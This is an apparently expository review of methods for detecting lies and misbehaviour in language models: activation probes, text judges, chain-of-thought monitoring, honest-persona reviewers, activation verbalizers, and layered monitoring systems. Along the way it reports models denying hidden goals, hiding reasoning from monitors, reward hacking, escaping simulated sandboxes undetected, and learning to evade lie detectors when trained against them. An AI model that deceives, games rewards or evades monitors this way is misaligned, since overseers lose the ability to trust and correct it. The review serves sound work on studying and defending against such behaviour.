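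The monitor flags an answer only when the user asked for the truth, a truth probe classifies the answer as false, and a different answer can be decoded from the model's activations, such as "Canberra" when the model names another city. The first condition keeps the monitor from flagging accurate summaries of mistaken articles, and the second keeps it from flagging models that have sincerely changed their minds. The third prevents a false alarm when the truth probe misfires on an answer that the model has no reason to doubt.

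The requirement that the answer came from the prompt has a bigger drawback. It prevents false alarms when a model represents the right city but fails to output it, but it also excludes lies that the model makes up itself, including denials of a hidden goal. The last two rows have identical readings, so no rule based on these four conditions can separate them. The flag is therefore suited to detecting undue deference to documents and users, but detecting hidden goals would need something else.

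The flag would miss some lies even within its range. If the monitor detected each of the four conditions 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would detect all four together only 66% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power). The truth reading is probably the weakest part. Ying and colleagues' truth probes scored only about 0.55 on lies told to agree with a user, the case in the top row. Accuracies from separate studies can't simply be multiplied this way, because they come from different models and tasks.

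EleutherAI's entry in the Aletheia lie-detection contest used a simpler combination. Because its probes sometimes reversed their rankings, the team let a probe affect the verdict only if the conversation included tool use and a second model found no factual claims to check. The team also suggests using several narrow probes, such as one that detects a change of mind partway through a conversation, to decide which detector should examine an answer.

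### How many flags would be right

When lies are rare, most of a good detector's flags can be wrong. The best result on the eight model organisms in the previous section was 94% of lies caught, at a threshold that flags about 2% of honest denials. Suppose that a monitor does as well on 10,000 ordinary answers, of which 100 are lies. It flags 94 lies and 2% of the 9,900 honest answers, which is 198. Only 94 of the 292 flags, or 32%, are right. In general,

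share of flags that are right = r·p ÷ (r·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the share of answers that are lies, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate.

| Lies in 10,000 answers | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 940 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 94 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | 9.4 | 199.8 | 4.5% |

With the median recall on those organisms, 40%, the share of flags that are correct would be 17% for 100 lies and 2% for 10. Even catching all ten lies in the bottom row would raise the share only to 4.8%. For half the flags in that row to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%. Measuring a rate that low takes many honest answers, because only about nine in 10,000 would cross the threshold.

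A second check helps more. If it kept 90% of the flagged lies and cleared 90% of the flagged honest answers, about 85 lies and 20 honest answers would remain from the middle row, and 81% of the flags would be right. In the bottom row, the share would rise to 30%. This is the main argument for combining conditions, but it assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. An honest summary of a false article, for example, could set off both a truth probe and a conflict probe.

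The total number of flags can also provide evidence about a model, even when nobody knows which flags are right. With a false-positive rate of 2%, an entirely honest model would get about 200 flags in 10,000 answers, with a standard deviation of 14, so 292 flags would be strong evidence that something had changed. This works only if the false-positive rate is known. At 3%, an honest model would get about 300 flags, and the rate can easily shift by a percentage point when the traffic changes, as it did for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe.

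### What to do with a flagged answer

Asking the question again neutrally, without the document or the user's opinion, takes less computation than any other response to a flagged answer. A company with enough computing power to do this for every answer would not need a probe to find the replies that a prompt had changed. The probe saves computation because ten neutral runs for each of the 292 flagged answers make 2,920 runs, compared with 100,000 for all the answers.

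If the model answers differently on the neutral run, that doesn't prove it lied, since the document may have persuaded it. A model organism that denies its goal will deny it on both runs, so matching answers don't prove honesty either.

Another response is to have the model disclose the conflict, for example by saying that the article recommends one treatment but that it would otherwise have advised another. The models that Luo and colleagues tested did this in only about a third of cases. Disclosure helps the user whether or not the model was being dishonest, and a false alarm only adds an unneeded sentence. But it depends on the model's cooperation, so it can remedy silent deference but not a model's attempt to hide something.

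The *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitors that trigger either automated safeguards or human review. Human review costs the most. If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, a reviewer would read about three flagged answers for every lie, and if only 10 are lies, about 22 for every lie. The reviewer can't look up what the model believes, so each flagged answer should come with the neutral reruns and any written reasoning. It makes sense to reserve human review for cases that are still suspicious after the automatic checks, or where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

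### Judges that read only the text

A probe is worth running only if it adds something to simpler methods, and the main competitor is a second language model that reads the conversation. EleutherAI built such a judge from Qwen 3.5 9B, a model much smaller than most of those it was checking. The judge works in four passes:

1. With the suspect's final reply hidden, it answers the user's question from its own knowledge.
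2. It rewrites the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out persona, emphasis and hedging.
3. It decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive, choosing between options A and B.
4. It decides again with the options in the opposite order, to cancel any preference for one letter.

For a second version with access to the suspect's internals, the team showed the suspect its own conversation, framed as an audit, and asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest. They added the difference between the suspect's output scores for "no" and "yes" to the judge's verdict, along with the restricted probe. The table gives average AUROC across three model families on the contest's two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

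| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' simple judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| EleutherAI's judge, text only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's judge with internal signals | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Organisers' probe with the best overall average | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Organisers' self-evaluation by the suspect | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Access to internals raised the overall AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945 and balanced accuracy from 0.832 to 0.890. Balanced accuracy rose more, so internals may have helped mostly with cases near the threshold. Another team, SAIN Groningen, finished ahead with about 0.95 from text and 0.97 with internals, a similarly small gap.

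The judge does well partly because it knows many of the same facts as the suspect. EleutherAI showed this with a test in which every reply was "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." They paired this reply with 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time. The reply is a lie only for the questions that Gemma can answer. Three judges told the two groups apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question did better, at about 0.82. Among questions with the same result on that check, the judges did no better than chance.

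So a text judge partly uses its own factual knowledge to infer what the suspect represents as true. This works well for answers like "Sydney", but it should fail where the suspect has much more knowledge than the judge, and where the question is about the suspect. In the same study, judges performed at chance on the suspect's denials about itself when there was no outside fact to check. In the previous section, internal readings and the self-report logit were useful for such denials, which suggests using a text judge for claims about the world and internal signals for a model's claims about itself.

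### Reading the reasoning

A monitor can also read a model's chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues' reasoning judge did this and was more successful than their probes. The method depends on models continuing to write down the relevant reasoning, and several recent findings suggest that they will do so less.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in tests by AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This finding covers only cases where models were explicitly instructed to leave content out, and AISI gave no figures on how often they do so in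 ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what drives these two abilities. Models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some architecture changes. Their control over what the reasoning contains can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on model-written text. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

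Monitors that read only actions are also becoming less effective. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

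These results strengthen the case for looking inside models, but they don't show that probes will do any better. When a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, the reasoning has to happen in its activations, where a probe could in principle find traces of it. But a probe trained on today's lies might not detect those traces, since probes have a poor record on unfamiliar lies.

### Asking a second persona

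Asking a model directly whether it lied fails if training has taught it to always deny it. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) address this by training a second, honest persona inside the same model. The persona is stored in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers can switch on and off. The model answers the user with the adapter off, so training the persona can't change its answers. The researchers then switch the adapter on and add a short prompt, and the persona reviews the answer, ending with "pass" or "fail".

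Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training reviews. For each task, it had the model's responses to a neutral prompt and to one that encouraged some kind of misbehaviour, so it had more information than an outside reader would. The researchers kept examples where the model seemed aware of misbehaving but this was not obvious from the visible text.

They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in the system that scores its answers, and to deny doing so. One quirk is a preference for answers that give a country's population in brackets. An outside reader cannot tell that the population figure is there to raise the score.

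| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model, asked directly | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, reading the answer | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona, adapter on for the whole text | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, adapter on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The two versions of the persona in the table were trained on ordinary Llama's answers, which contained none of the quirks. The reviews often named the quirk that an answer had exploited, so the persona must have drawn on what the model had learned. These reviews are better evidence than the score alone, because the ordinary Llama in the comparison was not trained as a reviewer, and such training might have raised its score too.

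It is less clear whether the persona's reports reflect what the model was representing while it answered. In the best version, the adapter is on for the whole text, so the model reprocesses its answer with altered weights. When Dietz and colleagues kept the original activations and used the adapter only for the review, the average fell to 84.8%. A variant trained on the organism's own answers reached 87.3% under the same restriction. The difference may not matter for an audit, because an auditor wants to know whether the goal is anywhere in the weights. But a monitor deciding whether a particular answer was a lie needs the original activations.

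The share of correct flags also depends on how common exploiting answers are. They made up half of the test answers. If they made up only 100 of 10,000, the best persona would flag about 97 of them along with 465 clean answers, so 17% of its flags would be correct.

### Translating activations into words

A probe answers one question that researchers chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead have a model describe an activation in ordinary language. Their system uses two copies of the model under study:

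activation → verbalizer → written description → reconstructor → rebuilt activation

The verbalizer turns the activation into text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation resemble the original. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate, so the verbalizer learns to include it.

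The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but in three Claude models they became more informative as training went on, by the researchers' measures. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up these findings with other methods. They also had automated agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents that could read the descriptions did better than those with other tools.

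A model's unspoken belief that it is being tested is a clear case of latent knowledge, and it makes detector scores from tests harder to trust. The descriptions revealed this belief without anyone first training a probe for it, which is the method's main advantage over probes. However, a fluent description may contain inaccurate details that help the reconstructor or at least don't hinder it. An investigator can check a surprising description with other methods, as the researchers did, but there is no time for that when a monitor must act on each answer.

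### Probes on cheating agents

The largest test of activation monitors outside the study of lies concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task without doing what the task was for. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire ran three of the most capable open models on three sets of tasks for AI agents and counted reward hacking in 50 to 96% of the runs. The count is broad and includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution when the instructions were to work one out.

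The researchers found a direction in the activations by comparing averages over simple, artificial code examples. Of the internet passages that activated it most, one was about computer makers who tune their machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about a system for drawing street maps that had cheated by hiding information in its images. Neither passage is about an agent's code, so the direction seems to represent something like gaming a measure. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that monitors of written reasoning missed, and that they worked well beyond their training data.

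This is encouraging for probes, but detecting cheating is easier than detecting lies in two respects. If half of all runs involve cheating, 98% of the flags from a probe with 94% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would be correct. Researchers can also label cheating from what an agent did, without establishing what it believed. Even if an agent "knows" it is cheating, as the title puts it, that would not show it is lying, because it may say openly that it is gaming the test.

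The study also argues for probes on grounds of cost. Goodfire notes that a recent Anthropic investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. Nobody could read that many, and running a second large model over all of them would be slow and expensive. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a post on LessWrong, explains that probes cost almost nothing to run because the model has already computed the activations, whereas a monitor as large as the model itself could double the cost. But a 2% false-positive rate on 481 million honest transcripts would produce about 9.6 million false flags, so the transcripts a probe flags would still need a further check.

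### Monitors in use

OpenAI monitors its own internal traffic with a layered system of this kind. The company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The system targets misaligned and unauthorised behaviour in general, so it corresponds to what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope.

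Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models completely towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the decline of text-based monitoring as one reason. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. The other reasons include recent incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was representing when it acted, and activation readings can help them even when they come too late to stop the action.

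In the typical monitoring setup, one advanced model reviews another's actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties this setup relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

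### Training on a detector's score

A company that can detect a model's lies will be tempted to train the model not to tell them, but this could teach it to evade the detector instead of being honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each of their 65,000 examples pairs a truthful reply with a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful reply reports the incident, which the deceptive one denies.

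The researchers trained a linear detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They assumed that ordinary raters prefer a lie they don't notice, and that a flagged reply goes to a more careful and more expensive rater. A truthful reply earned a reward of 1, an unnoticed lie 2 and a flagged lie −1. If a detector catches a share T of lies, a lie picked at random earns on average

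2(1 − T) − T = 2 − 3T

which is less than the reward for the truth whenever T is above one third. On this calculation even a mediocre detector should make honesty pay.

In practice, the detector had to be much better. With reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own answers and learns from the rewards, more than 85% of the final model's answers were deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. When the detector caught 95%, only 8% were deceptive. The calculation fails because a model that can explore does not pick its lies at random. A method that learns from a fixed set of paired answers, and so explores much less, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

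Cundy and Gleave conclude that such training is safest when the detector catches more than 90% of the relevant lies, the training method leaves little room for exploration, a strong penalty keeps the model close to a trusted honest version, and a monitor not used in training checks the result. They used one dataset and small models, and they doubt that developers of the largest reasoning models could keep the penalty strong enough.

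The detection task was also easy, because every lie contradicted something in the prompt. At its strict threshold, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies that the transcript does not reveal, far below the 90% that the first condition requires. Lowering the threshold would catch more lies but would also send many more honest answers to the expensive rater.

This limits what a company can safely do with its flags. Cundy and Gleave point out that telling human raters when a probe fires, and later training the model on their ratings, has the same effect as training on the detector. Rewarding the model for neutral reruns or disclosures also has this effect if only flagged answers receive them. If flags reach the training data by any of these routes, a later fall in flags could mean either that the model lies less or that the monitor no longer detects its lies.
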